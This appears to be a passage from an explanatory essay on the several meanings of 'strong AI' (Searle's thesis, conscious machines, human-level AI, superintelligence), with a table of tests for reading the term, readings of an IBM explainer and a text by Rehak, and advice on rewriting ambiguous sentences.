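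Elamrani found 166 Google Scholar results for "artificial consciousness" or "machine consciousness" from 1950 to 2009, 343 from 2010 to 2019, and 480 from 2020 to early 2025. This suggests growing interest in conscious machines, but she didn't count uses of "strong AI". The mind sense of "strong AI" might even have become less common, because researchers who can write "artificial consciousness" have less need for it.

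### Five tests for an unlabelled text

When a writer uses "strong AI" without defining it, five features of the text can help to identify the meaning.

| Feature | Thesis about minds | Conscious machine | Human-level machine | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Computers as tools for studying the mind | Machines that only simulate thought | Narrow AI | Human-level AI |
| Grammar | A view that people hold or reject | Often "a strong AI" or a plural | Often "a strong AI" or a plural | Often "a strong AI" or a plural |
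| What would settle it | An argument that the right program is enough for a mind | A machine that has experiences | A machine that does the full range of human intellectual work | A machine that far surpasses everyone |
| Forecast date | None | Possible | Common | Common |
| Usual citation | Searle | Searle | Kurzweil or writers on AGI | Good, Vinge or Bostrom |

The best guide to what a text means by "strong AI" is its account of what would count as achieving it, because that comes closest to a definition. The contrast it draws between strong AI and other AI is nearly as useful, provided that the text explains it. The word "weak" alone doesn't help, since it is as ambiguous as "strong".

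A writer who uses "a strong AI" or "strong AIs" means a machine, but the grammar doesn't show which kind. A predicted date for strong AI also suggests that the writer means a machine, usually one defined by its abilities, although researchers in the 2025 survey by Dreksler and her colleagues gave dates for AI with subjective experience.

Citations are the weakest guide, because people cite Searle whichever meaning of "strong AI" they use. *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* quotes his definition and then defines a robot's cognitive states by the contents of its knowledge database. By that account, a robot could know that a door is open just by having the right sentence stored as known, whereas Searle would say that it had only stored symbols.

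### IBM's explainer on AGI

Bergmann and Downie contrast strong AI with weak AI, which they call "simply a tool" for a conscious mind to use. Searle also called weak AI a tool, but specifically one for studying the mind. Except where they quote him, they use "strong AI" to mean a system rather than a thesis. The system must be conscious, and they say strong AI is "not explicitly concerned with relative performance on various tasks". The forecasts they report are for human-level AI, with no separate date for strong AI.

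These features all suggest that "strong AI" here means a conscious machine. But they also say that strong AI is "generally analogous to AGI", just as weak AI is to narrow AI, which seems to conflict with that meaning. The best reading is that each pair contrasts an ambitious kind of AI with a modest one. The pairs don't have to divide machines in the same way, since a conscious machine with the abilities of a dog would be strong AI but not AGI.

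Bergmann and Downie explain that people confuse the terms because they usually assume that general intelligence either requires consciousness or produces it. Later on the page, Bergmann and Downie call consciousness "a higher bar for AGI", which implies that a strong AI must already have human-level ability. But by their own account a strong AI need not have that ability, so consciousness is a separate standard rather than a higher one.

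### A passage where the tests conflict

Rehak writes that there have been two main understandings of AI: strong AI (or AGI) and weak AI (or "artificial narrow intelligence"). He describes the goal of AGI as human-like intelligence with "perception, agency, consciousness, intentions and maybe even emotions", citing Turing and Kurzweil.

The contrast with narrow AI and the citations suggest a machine with human-level ability, but he also requires the machine to have consciousness, which suggests the other meaning. He gives no date, and his grammar doesn't show which meaning he intends, because he uses "strong AI" both for an understanding of AI and for something to create. He would count the machine as a success only if it had human-like intelligence *and* was conscious, so neither meaning is enough by itself.

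This affects how to read his next claim, that AGI so far exists only in fiction, in characters such as HAL 9000 and Data from *Star Trek*. If AGI must be conscious, the claim would remain true even after a machine could do everything Data does, as long as the machine had no experiences. The claim therefore doesn't imply that no real machine has human-level abilities, though a reader might take it that way.

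In the same chapter, Rehak describes how such confusion arises. He argues that a technical term does no harm while specialists use it among themselves, but easily loses its context and limits when it spreads to other fields. His example is "transparency", which political scientists use to mean that something is visible and computer scientists use to mean that it is invisible.

### How to rewrite an ambiguous sentence

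The sentence "Strong AI is still decades away" can't be about Searle's thesis, because a thesis is true or false already. It could be any of three predictions about machines. A clearer version would state what the machine must do or experience, and replace "decades away" with a date and some indication of how likely the prediction is:

- "There will probably be no machine with conscious experiences before 2050."
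- "There will probably be no machine that does every intellectual task as well as a typical person before 2050."
- "There will probably be no machine far more capable than the cleverest human before 2050."

"Strong AI is impossible" may well be a claim about minds, in which case the writer could say, "Running a program can never be enough to give a computer a mind." A writer predicting what machines will be able to do could say, "No machine will ever match people at every intellectual task."

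Replacing "strong AI" with "AGI" doesn't make the meaning clear, because some writers expect an AGI to be conscious and others don't. Tyler would drop the phrase "strong AI", but a journalist quoting someone else can't always do that. The journalist can instead add the speaker's definition, as in "List says that 'strong AI', by which he means AI with something closer to human flexibility, is 'increasingly becoming a reality'."
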